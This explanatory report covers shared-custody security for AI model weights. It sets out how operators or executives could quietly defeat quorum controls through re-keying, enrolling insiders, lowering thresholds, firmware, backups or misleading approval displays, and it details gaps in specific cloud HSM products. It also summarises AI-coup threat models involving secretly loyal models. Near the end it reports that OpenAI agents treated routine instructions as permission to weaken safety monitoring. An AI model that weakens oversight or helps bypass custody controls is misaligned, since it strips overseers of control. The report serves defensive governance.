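# Re-keying and reconfiguration of shared custody of AI model weights by those who run the infrastructure

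## How shared custody of model weights works, and which parts can be changed

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. RAND, an American research institute, described them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a readable copy can run the model on their own machines, without the safeguards the developer put around it.

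Under shared custody, no single person can unlock the weights. Several keyholders each control part of the means of access, and a minimum number of them, the quorum, must act together. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies govern the systems they use internally, suggests borrowing this kind of dual control from nuclear weapons practice.

Shared custody works well enough against a thief or a single rogue employee, but protecting the weights from the company's own leadership is harder. The operator who administers the machines holding the keys and approvals replaces keys, enrols keyholders, updates firmware and keeps backups. The operator also takes instructions from the company's executives. If the operator can change the arrangement alone, the executives may be able to reduce the number of keyholders required from, for example, five to one, while the other four still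 believe they are needed.

### How encryption protects stored weights

Two keys normally protect stored weights. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the usual procedure. Software generates a data key, typically a random 256-bit number, and encrypts the data with it. A second key then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The wrapped data key is stored beside the encrypted data but is useless without the wrapping key, which never leaves the key-management service (KMS), the system that stores such keys and controls who may use them. To read the data, a program sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, receives it back unwrapped, and uses it to decrypt the data.

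The second key is used mostly because the weights are so large. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, but Google's service accepts at most 64 KiB per request. A 32-byte data key fits within that limit. Custody of the weights therefore depends on custody of the data key, which depends on permission to use the wrapping key.

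Replacing the wrapping key is therefore quick. The KMS unwraps the 32-byte data key and wraps it again under the new key, leaving the terabytes of encrypted weights unchanged. But this kind of re-keying doesn't stop someone who already has the data key, because that key stays the same. To shut that person out, the operator must re-encrypt the whole file under a new data key, and even then the old key still decrypts any old copies.

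The wrapping key usually lives in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) states that nobody, including its own operators, can view or export the readable keys in its key management service (KMS). This protects the key, but someone who wants the weights only needs to get the KMS to use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that decryption depends on "having authorization in the KMS API policy", the rules on who may ask the service for what, rather than on knowing the key. In their example, an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the policy to grant themselves decryption. A legitimate administrator acting on an executive's instruction starts out with the same power, which a quorum is meant to remove.

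### Dividing the key, or counting approvals

One way to build a quorum is to divide the key itself. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how, starting from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method needs one number per person.

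The method hides the secret in a polynomial. For a threshold of two, the polynomial is a straight line, f(x) = a + bx, where a is the secret and b is a random number. Each keyholder receives one point on the line. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, which means that only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Take the prime 17, the secret 7 and the random slope 5, so that f(x) = 7 + 5x. Three keyholders then receive these shares:

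- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 17, which leaves remainder 0
- f(3) = 22, which leaves remainder 5

Suppose the keyholders at positions 1 and 3 combine their shares. The line moves from 12 to 5 in two steps, so 2b = −7. Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, so b = 5. One step back from position 1 gives the secret, which is the value at zero, 12 − 5 = 7. The other pairs recover the same secret. Positions 1 and 2 give b = −12, which is 5 modulo 17, and again 12 − 5 = 7. Positions 2 and 3 give b = 5, and two steps back from position 2 gives 0 − 10 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17.

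A keyholder acting alone learns nothing about the secret. The person with share 12 knows only that a + b = 12, and for every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope fits. All seventeen secrets are equally likely, however much computing power the person has. A higher threshold needs a polynomial of higher degree (a parabola for three), and a real key needs a far larger prime, but the reasoning is the same.

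Eventually, though, someone has to combine the shares. Shamir imagined a company whose executives carry magnetic cards, any three of which let a machine rebuild the signing key, sign a cheque and then destroy the key. Shamir noted that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secret. But it does need protection against alteration, because an operator who can change its software to save the temporary copy could keep the whole key permanently after the keyholders use the machine once, even if they all act honestly.

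Threshold cryptography removes that weak point by having the keyholders' machines jointly compute the result that the key would have given, "without combining the private/secret key in any single place" (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). This protects model weights only partly. The wrapping key can stay in pieces permanently, but the joint computation produces the data key, and in any practical arrangement some machine must receive that key whole to decrypt two terabytes of weights.

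The other design keeps the wrapping key whole inside an HSM and has the device count approvals. AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI* describes one such product. Each key has its own quorum value, and the device will not unwrap with that key, or share it with another user, until enough users have approved. The keyholders sign approvals with credentials, and none of them holds any part of the key. Firmware, rather than mathematics, therefore enforces the threshold. It compares the number of valid signatures with a stored number, and the device has commands for changing that stored number.

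The two designs can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Thales, a French maker of HSMs, sells devices whose officers each carry a piece of a split secret on a small physical token. According to Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, the HSM checks and recombines the pieces, then opens a role or permits copying to a backup. The split secret grants access, but the encryption key stays whole in the device, so an outsider who carries a token can't infer from it that the key is split.

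The difference matters most when the keyholders change. An edit to an HSM's list takes effect immediately for everyone, but a departed keyholder's share still works with the old key unless the others destroy it or reshare the key. Resharing issues new shares of the same key, so it helps only if enough of the old shares no longer exist.

### A hypothetical lab

A hypothetical AI lab has five keyholders, two of its own executives and three outsiders (an audit firm, a university and a public agency). The threshold is three, meaning that any three shares can recover the key. This follows Shamir's recommendation of n = 2k − 1 shares for a threshold of k. The lab can lose any two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. The operator is the lab's own infrastructure team, which reports to the executives.

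None of the ten possible groups of three among the five people consists only of insiders, so the executives always need an outsider's approval. They need only one, however. If the university and the agency refuse but the audit firm agrees, the weights can be unlocked. To give the executives sole control, a quiet reconfiguration has to supply that one approval or make it unnecessary. The changes below are the smallest that would do so.

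| What the operator changes | Smallest change that leaves the two executives in control |
|---|---|
| The key | Wrap the data key a second time, under a key that the executives alone control |
| The list of holders | Enrol one more insider, or put an insider in an outsider's place |
| The threshold | Lower it from three to two |
| The firmware | Install a version that miscounts approvals or releases the key |
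| The recovery path | Restore a backup on a device that needs fewer approvals |
| The approval display | Show an outsider a routine request while they sign a different one |

Several of these changes are routine administration. AWS's *Domains and domain state* documents the commands its KMS staff use to add or remove operators and HSMs, modify quorum rules and rotate keys. Each command requires a quorum of those same staff. Any service that has to survive broken hardware and staff turnover needs similar commands, so a rule that simply forbids reconfiguration would not last long.

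To wrap the data key a second time, the operator needs it briefly in readable form, which happens whenever the model is legitimately loaded. Rotation is also routine, so news of it is unlikely to cause alarm. AWS, for example, replaces the internal keys that protect its customers' keys every day. An outsider who hears that the lab rotated its wrapping key still has to find out who controls the new one and whether a second wrapped copy of the data key exists elsewhere.

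New holders can join without any change to the existing shares. In the example modulo 17, anyone who has seen two shares can work out the whole line and compute a fourth point, f(4) = 27, which leaves remainder 10. This new share works together with any old one. Shamir counted this among the scheme's advantages, since a company can add an executive without affecting the others. He also pointed out that one person may hold several shares. If the threshold is three, a company president who holds three shares can sign alone. An outsider therefore can't tell from the number of shares how many people hold them, and needs to know who holds each one.

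Shared custody needs a recovery path, because keyholders can die and data centres can burn down. But if two people can restore a backup, the real threshold is two, even if the main device requires more. All the other settings depend on the firmware, which reads the list of holders, checks the number of approvals against the threshold, and controls whether a backup may leave the device.

Unlike the other changes, deceiving a keyholder through the display leaves the quorum intact. Three real keyholders give valid signatures, and the device counts them correctly. In the instructions for one AWS tool, keyholders approve an operation by signing a small token file, and the officer who requested the operation collects and submits the signatures. Few people could tell from such a file what they are authorising, so they rely on software to describe it. If the lab's operator also supplies that software,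 the outsider's approval is an independent check only if the description is accurate.

### Preventing, detecting and reversing a change

A custody scheme can prevent these changes, help outsiders detect them, or reverse them, and a scheme that does one does not necessarily do the others. It prevents a change if the change fails without the outsiders' agreement. The outsiders can detect a change that goes through if it leaves a trace that reaches them. Reversing a change restores the old arrangement.

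The obvious safeguard is to require the same quorum for any reconfiguration as for unlocking the weights. Otherwise, as Thales says of its own product, an administrator could alter the voter numbers and bypass the quorum. But this rule covers only changes made through the mechanism. An operator who can load new firmware can replace the mechanism itself, so the rule must also cover firmware updates and be enforced by something the operator cannot rewrite.

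Detection depends on who sees the evidence. AWS logs both the use and the management of KMS keys. For the hypothetical lab, such logs help only if the three outsiders receive them by a route that prevents the lab's operator from altering or blocking them. Inspection by outsiders also provides evidence, though an assessor sees the devices only on the day of the visit. For its payment service, AWS has independent assessors verify the HSMs' firmware, change control and operator access, according to AWS's *Internal operations*.

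How useful detection is depends on when it happens. Suppose the lab's operator lowers the threshold to two at 2:00 a.m. on Monday, and the executives approve an unlocking a minute later. Copying two terabytes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. By 3:00 a.m. the operator has set the threshold back to three. An outsider who checks only the settings on Friday will find them correct, and even one who reads a complete log that day will learn what happened only after a readable copy has existed for four days.

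The operator can restore the original settings after changing them, but cannot undo the copying of the weights. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, an episode that *Preventing AI Misuse* mentions, Meta could not have recalled them by changing keys. Late detection still exposes the people responsible, and the prospect of it may deter them. It also lets the outsiders insist on better terms for the next model. To protect the current model, the outsiders must learn of a change before it takes effect. A compulsory delay of, say, a week between the announcement of a new threshold and its first use would allow this, provided that the operator cannot shorten the delay.

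Even a perfect quorum over stored weights does not protect them while the model is running, because the processor needs the decrypted weights to multiply them with the user's input. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat full decryption as a requirement for this reason. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them, could in theory remove this requirement, but *LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts its overhead for full language models at 10,000 to 100,000 times ordinary computation.

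Computing on encrypted data is getting faster. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) with an eight-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. But this work aims to hide the user's prompt from the server rather than to hide the weights, and in Fan and colleagues' system the server holds the weights in readable form throughout. Methods that also hide the weights are slower. One test with a seven-billion-parameter model took about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies. Frontier models are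 at least a hundred times larger than the models in these tests.

Engineers can now limit where the weights are readable by decrypting them only inside an isolated area of a processor. The KMS releases the data key only after attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running. This reduces the operator's access but does not eliminate it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever controls the build of that software could add a function that leaks the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that isolated areas on conventional processors were not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. A lab's executives would have a further advantage in such an attack because they own the building that houses the processors.

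The weights are also exposed before custody begins. Training usually takes place outside any isolated area, so a finished model first exists as unencrypted files in its owner's storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose either destroying those files once the encrypted version is ready or training inside the isolated area from the start. If the hypothetical lab does neither, its executives can use the unencrypted files without reconfiguring anything, because the five keyholders control only the encrypted copy.

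## How AI developers protect weights today, and who administers the protection

In the hypothetical lab, outsiders hold three of the five key shares. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a simpler arrangement in its February 2026 risk report. Anyone who wants access to model weights needs a second employee to approve the request, which is in effect a quorum of two Anthropic employees.

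No leading AI developer appears to have published an arrangement in which outsiders hold shares of the key or must approve configuration changes. Anthropic has published enough about its own controls to show what a developer can use instead and who administers those controls.

### Approval by a second employee

Large technology companies used this kind of approval before AI developers did. *Frontier Model Security*, an early statement of Anthropic's position, describes a system of "multi-party authorization" in which nobody has standing access to critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. Plans Anthropic published in October 2024 added a prompt on a hardware device and compulsory code review for production software. By May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization and "change management protocols"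 among the measures protecting its weights from non-state attackers.

The February 2026 report lists ten controls. Besides the second approval, they include limits on outgoing network traffic, a list of permitted software, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, and central monitoring for unusual activity. They also include "hardware security keys", which are tokens that employees use to log in, not HSMs. Custody of encryption keys in an HSM is not among the ten. Anthropic may well use HSMs anyway, but an outsider cannot tell from the list how many approvals such a device would need.

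The one-sentence description of the second approval does not specify whether the approver must come from a different team or who can edit the list of approvers. Anthropic withheld some further detail about this control for public safety. That is a reasonable precaution against thieves, but it also means an outsider could not tell if the rule changed.

Anthropic also planned to require engineers to define all new production infrastructure in code, and to have the security team review every infrastructure change. A lone administrator would then find it hard to alter the system quietly, because colleagues would see the change in the code. Under the same plans, an Executive Risk Council sponsored by the company's executives would oversee the security programmes. The reviewers would therefore answer indirectly to the executives, whom shared custody would have to restrain.

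### Which attackers the protection should stop

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts protection into five security levels, according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations |
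| SL5 | The most capable states, in operations to which they give top priority |

RAND describes the amateur attacker as one competent person with a few days and up to $1,000, and the most capable attacker as about a thousand specialists with years to work and up to $1 billion.

Anthropic calls the protection around its stronger models AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It should stop most thieves without state backing, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It explicitly does not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom the February report defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Almost anyone who could quietly reconfigure shared custody of the weights fits that definition. Controls such as the second approval may still hinder them, but Anthropic does not promise this.

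Until May 2025 the exclusion was narrower, covering only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, explains why Anthropic widened it. ASL-3 mainly addresses the danger that many people with basic technical training could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They would need an unguarded model, and would be more likely to get one by bypassing the safeguards than by stealing weights, so the few employees capable of theft barely change the risk.

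That reasoning is sound for the danger it addresses, but not for a danger that requires only one person with an unguarded model, such as an executive seeking power.

The exclusion was still in force in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis of the company's second risk report. Anthropic also said in its report that no frontier developer yet protects its weights against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. The ten controls remained, but caveats on six were redacted, with no indication of which six.

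### A rogue employee and a chief executive

A control that works against an employee may do little against the executives. Suppose the operator caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, a thousandth of the speed in the earlier example. Copying two terabytes then takes about eighteen and a half days instead of 27 minutes, which gives the security team plenty of time to notice. A researcher cannot raise the cap, but an executive can tell the network team to raise it for an afternoon and plausibly say that a model is being moved to a new data centre, which also takes a lot of bandwidth. The same executive directs the security team that receives any alert.

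RAND's scale ranks attackers mainly by skill and resources, but an executive needs little of either. An executive needs other people to raise the cap and approve the access, and any of them may refuse or tell a colleague. In a company that relies on approval by a second employee, this need for cooperation is probably the strongest protection against the leadership, although it depends on people understanding what they are being asked to do.

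A developer may not notice a change to its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to the same blog post, Anthropic ran all the traffic from its human-feedback vendors without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached the reviewers, and the company took eleven months to find the problem. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The setting had nothing to do with encryption keys, and nobody seems to have meant any harm.

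Anthropic's policy does address executives, in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Developers would probably need controls that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use. The policy treats this as a separate requirement from preventing theft, for which it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, so a company could keep out most foreign intelligence services without restraining its own chief executive.

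Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unless other developers follow them too. Its own plan is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour, including by human insiders. It also plans ambitious security research, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that two such projects had begun by April 2026. These are public goals rather than binding commitments. The logs could expose an executive's request if someone the executive cannot overrule also reads them.

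The threshold may not be far off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The case for security against executives

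In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest argument for restraining executives. They start by observing that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, whose ability to refuse spreads power through a society. AI systems that outperform human experts could replace those people and obey a single person. Someone with exclusive access to such systems could also use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers.

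The leaders of an AI company would be unusually well placed to do this. They could demand exclusive access to the best model, or to a version without safeguards. They could also have a model trained to be secretly loyal to them and have it build the same loyalty into its successors, one of which might eventually control military equipment. As AI replaced the company's employees, fewer people would be able to notice. Davidson and colleagues regard senior executives as the most serious security threat because executives might "have or demand permissions" that others lack, and conclude that security must hold against even the most senior insiders.

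The argument depends on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and on some executive being willing to try. That willingness is hard to assess, but the harm would be enormous and perhaps permanent, so even a small probability could justify precautions. According to the paper, leaders may also only think of seizing power when they see a clear opportunity. If so, a control that makes an attempt harder without preventing it is still worth having.

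Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader who can order their proposed safeguards built could, in many cases, also order them removed. But they argue that some safeguards, such as government oversight, are beyond one leader's power to remove, and that others become harder to remove once they are established, well justified and easy to operate. Ease of operation matters because a control that slows down every researcher gives an executive a plausible excuse to abolish it.

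Their technical proposals include requiring several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and assigning different human teams to different stages of development. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and storing it in several safe places. Comparing fingerprints later would show whether anybody had altered the model. It would not detect a new keyholder, a lower threshold or copying, since a stolen copy has the same fingerprint as the original.

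Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* builds on this work and pays more attention to how a company changes its systems. In Banerjee's scenario, an insider trains a secretly loyal model and must then get the company to adopt it as the main model for internal use. The insider could replace the files in cloud storage, but Banerjee thinks the easiest way is to persuade colleagues to adopt the model by giving it an attractive new ability. They would then approve the change in good faith, much like a keyholder who signs a request that the display shows incorrectly.

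Banerjee proposes that several people should have to authorise any critical update. Independent teams would have to sign off before a model is promoted, and each promotion would leave a record that nobody can alter. Outside auditors would regularly examine the deployment process. The storage system would keep old versions of the files and check them for tampering. Banerjee thinks most of this needs little new research, and that the difficulty is getting companies to build it and accept the lost productivity.

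For custody, this means requiring a quorum to change the configuration as well as to access the weights. But Banerjee's independent teams still belong to one company, and the outside auditors review changes after they are made. To restrain executives, the arrangement would need at least one approver whom they cannot dismiss or instruct.

### When the operator is a cloud company

Other companies often operate some of the machines that run a developer's models. Anthropic's February report lists Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. The cloud companies therefore own and maintain some of the machines that process the model's weights, and they also develop AI models.

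*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, by Habryka, who runs the AI safety discussion forum LessWrong, argued that cloud providers' access to the weights put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The version then in force promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned that such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, with a senior executive's backing, would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding Claude's weights. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders, but Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, as did the people Habryka consulted.

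Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, who worked on security, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protection in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether that meant a cloud company could not extract the weights even with its executives' support. Clinton answered that the May 2025 amendment on sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky also considered the scenario outside the policy's scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, and thought it natural to count people with authorised access as insiders whoever employed them.

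The disagreement then moved to the meaning of "access". The policy's definition covered people with access to systems that process weights. Habryka estimated that, on Anthropic's reading, this meant 2,000 to 3,000 people, where readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and could not explain why the text was worded differently. This narrower reading excludes fewer people, but it weakens the company's first answer. Under it, a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise of protection applies. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic kept that promise, while Habryka thought it probably did not.

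Participants in one discussion disagreed about how much a cloud company's staff could do. One commenter pointed out that AWS designed its Nitro servers without any mechanism for its own personnel to read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the design. Someone replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have often found ways into it. Neither side thought a theft likely at the time. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

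Karnofsky promised to press for clearer wording. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped its detailed lists of required controls. The risk report of the same month still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", but does not specify whether they must work for Anthropic. The July 2026 policy mentions "employees and contractors" in its recommendations to the industry. That wording does not clarify the status of a cloud company's executives, so both readings of the exclusion remain possible.

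If the hypothetical lab keeps its wrapping key in a cloud service, the cloud company becomes a second operator of the shared custody arrangement. The lab's administrators write the rules on who may use the key, while the cloud company's staff maintain the devices that apply those rules. The lab's executives can give orders only to their own administrators. This division of control could help the three outside keyholders if the cloud company refused the lab's request to weaken the quorum, but it could also hurt them, because another company's leadership could change something the quorum depends on.

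AI agents, as well as people, may administer the infrastructure behind custody of the weights. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders currently learn about Anthropic's security mainly from its risk reports, which the policy requires every three to six months. Anthropic commits to follow the practices a report describes or disclose noteworthy deviations, even temporary ones, generally in the next report. If the operator suspended the second approval for an hour, outsiders might learn of it months later. They would also depend on the leadership's honesty, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report.

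Employees provide some check on this. Anthropic must show the complete report to at least 200 of them, including perhaps a security engineer who might recognise a false description. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside firm to check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

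Outside evaluators have had closer access at Anthropic since October 2026. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), although Anthropic can require redactions.

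Those redactions can be extensive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In a dispute over custody, that right would let METR tell readers that something important was missing, even if it could not describe a suspicious change.

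It is unclear whether METR may examine custody settings. Anthropic describes the purpose as independent assessment of its models and safety practices, which could include those settings. Both METR publications of November 2026 are about the automation of AI research. The nearest precedent is a test earlier that year, described in the blog post on the August risk report. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses. A similar test of the approval system would have to cover who can approve access to weights, who can change the list of approvers, and whether there is another way to get the key.

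OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI has not made clear whether that scope includes custody of its weights. The company can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. For shared custody, a delay could do more damage than a redaction, because a late warning cannot protect the current model.

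## What administrators can change in commercial key-management systems

A developer that wants more than a second employee's approval can buy a product with a quorum built in. Four such products have detailed public documentation. AWS CloudHSM, Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM and Google's single-tenant Cloud HSM are cloud services that give each customer exclusive use of HSMs or isolated parts of them. HashiCorp's Vault is a program that stores keys and passwords, and companies usually run it on their own servers.

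All four systems can stop a lone administrator from making certain changes, but the changes differ. For model weights, which changes require a quorum matters more than the size of the quorum. If a quorum is required only for recovery, or only for changing the list of administrators, a single administrator can still edit the ordinary permissions that control who can decrypt the weights.

| | AWS CloudHSM | Azure Managed HSM | Google single-tenant Cloud HSM | HashiCorp Vault |
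|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create users or keyholders | Administrators, with a quorum if the customer turns it on | Administrators assign roles; the customer picks recovery keyholders at activation | A quorum for keyholders; cloud administrators for everyone else | A quorum to replace keyholders; administrators for everyone else |
| Change the threshold | The current quorum | The customer sets it at activation | Nobody | The current quorum |
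| Export or restore a backup | AWS makes the backups | Administrators make backups; rebuilding a lost HSM takes the recovery quorum | Google copies keys between its devices; one keyholder can approve a key used for export | Whoever runs the storage can copy it; opening the copy takes the shares or a cloud key |
| Update firmware or software | AWS | Microsoft | Google | The customer's own staff |
| Delete a key | The key's owner | Administrators, within the limits of purge protection | Key administrators, after 30 days by default; a quorum for the whole instance | Administrators |
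| Quorum sizes | The customer's choice; a value of one means no quorum | 3 to 10 recovery keys | 3 to 16 keyholders; at least two approvals, but fewer than the total | 3 of 5 by default |

### Quorums over keys and over administrators

CloudHSM has two separate quorums. One is specific to each key. The customer sets it when generating or importing the key, and it can't exceed the number of users who share the key. AWS gives unwrapping, signing, sharing the key and changing its attributes as examples of what this quorum covers. Ordinary decryption isn't among the examples, so the hypothetical lab would do well to create a wrapping key that can only unwrap other keys. Loosening that restriction later would mean changing an attribute, which also requires the quorum.

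The other quorum applies to the administrators, who can create and delete users, reset passwords, set thresholds and deactivate quorum authentication. This quorum is optional, but AWS says that once a customer configures it, a user-management command from a single administrator fails.

Two numbers control this second quorum. The "user" value is the number of approvals needed to change users, and the "quorum" value is the number needed to change the thresholds. According to AWS, changing a threshold takes at least as many approvals as the current value, so two administrators cannot reduce a threshold of three. The "quorum" value must also be at least as high as the "user" value. Yet AWS's example begins with a "user" value of two and a "quorum" value of one, and a single administrator then raises the "quorum" value to two. That change makes the arrangement stricter, but before it, an outsider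 who asked only how many people must approve a new user would be told "two" and would not learn that one person could change a threshold.

The administrators' quorum matters even if outsiders help approve use of the key. Suppose the lab's three outside keyholders must approve every unwrapping, but all the administrators are lab employees. Those employees can agree among themselves to reset the outsiders' passwords, delete their accounts or deactivate quorum authentication, and the device will accept each change. This may be enough to unwrap the data key, depending on how the device treats a key whose approvers are gone, and outside keyholders should not have to rely on that behavior.

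Google took a stricter approach to the threshold. *Introducing Single-tenant Cloud HSM to support more data encryption control* (Bapat and Rad, 2026) describes a service that requires a quorum so that no one person can make unauthorised changes. According to Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview*, an administrator proposes each sensitive operation, enough quorum members sign a challenge with their own control keys, and someone then executes it. A proposal expires after 24 hours. The customer creates the control keys outside Google's cloud, so Google never has the private halves.

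A customer can have three to sixteen quorum members, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud kms single-tenant-hsm create*. The threshold must be at least two and lower than the number of members, and Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* states that nobody can change it after setup. The lab's three-of-five arrangement would therefore be possible, and its operator could not reduce the threshold to two.

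The membership can still change. Adding a member takes a quorum of the existing members and a signature from the new one. In the lab, the two executives and the audit firm make up a quorum, so they can add another insider without the university or the public agency. The group then has six members but the threshold is still three, so the three insiders can approve everything from then on. The audit firm's one signature has removed the outsiders' veto, though the firm may have thought it was approving a replacement for a retiring colleague. Once approved, the operation takes 15 to 30 minutes.

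Google's quorum does not cover decryption. Developers can create keys without the quorum, and Google Cloud states that "using single-tenant Cloud HSM keys doesn't require special permissions". Developers need only the permission required to use any other key in Google's cloud. The lab's cloud administrators grant that permission and could give it to an executive within minutes, without asking any quorum member.

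A quorum must refresh the instance at least every 730 days, or it shuts down and its keys stop working. If all three outsiders refuse, the executives eventually lose the use of the key, but by then they may have had two years to copy the weights. In a three-of-five arrangement, the outsiders also have enough votes to disable the instance immediately. They would still need someone to propose and execute the operation, and the lab's cloud administrators decide who has those roles.

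### Azure's security domain

Azure uses a quorum to protect the recovery of a Managed HSM. When a customer sets up the HSM, the service generates a security domain, an encrypted bundle that the customer needs to rebuild the HSM after a disaster. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the customer creates three to ten RSA key pairs, sends Microsoft the public keys to encrypt the bundle, chooses how many private keys are needed to decrypt it (the quorum), and downloads it. Until the customer downloads the bundle, nobody can create keys in the HSM or assign roles.

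If every device in the HSM fails, enough keyholders must use their private keys to open the bundle for a replacement. Microsoft has no copy it could use instead, so a customer that has lost too many private keys cannot recover from such a failure. Microsoft therefore advises customers to keep the private keys offline and to require several people for recovery, so that no individual controls it.

Each public key comes in a certificate with an expiry date, but Microsoft's *Quickstart* notes that an expired certificate can still restore the security domain, so a keyholder who left the lab years ago may still count toward the recovery quorum.

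None of these keyholders has a say in everyday decryption. After setup, the Azure account that created the HSM can perform any operation on it, and nobody else can do anything until an administrator assigns them a role. An executive who wants the weights needs a role, and getting one doesn't require a private key. If the lab gave three of its five recovery keys to outsiders, insiders would find it hard to secretly rebuild the HSM on other hardware, but this would close only one of the six routes to sole control in the hypothetical lab. The outsiders would also want to know whether an administrator can download a second bundle, encrypted to different people, while the HSM is running.

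### Exports, firmware and deletion

An HSM normally keeps its keys inside, but customers who use several clouds sometimes need to move them. Google lets these customers enable "key portability" when they create an instance. A key that its creator marked as wrappable can then leave the HSM, encrypted under a wrapping key that the customer made elsewhere and imported. Only one quorum member has to approve the imported key for it to become trusted, so the threshold for exporting wrappable keys is effectively one, whatever the instance's threshold is. Since the customer may have kept a copy of the wrapping key, the exported key is no longer under the HSM's control.

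Google Cloud does not let anyone mark a key as wrappable after its creation, so an outsider can check the lab's wrapping key once, at the beginning. The outsider can use the attestation statement that the HSM signs for every key it generates or imports. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture*, the statement shows whether the key is extractable, and its certificates lead back to both Google and the HSM's manufacturer. But the statement covers only that key, so even a genuine statement will not show whether the lab has also wrapped the data key under another key.

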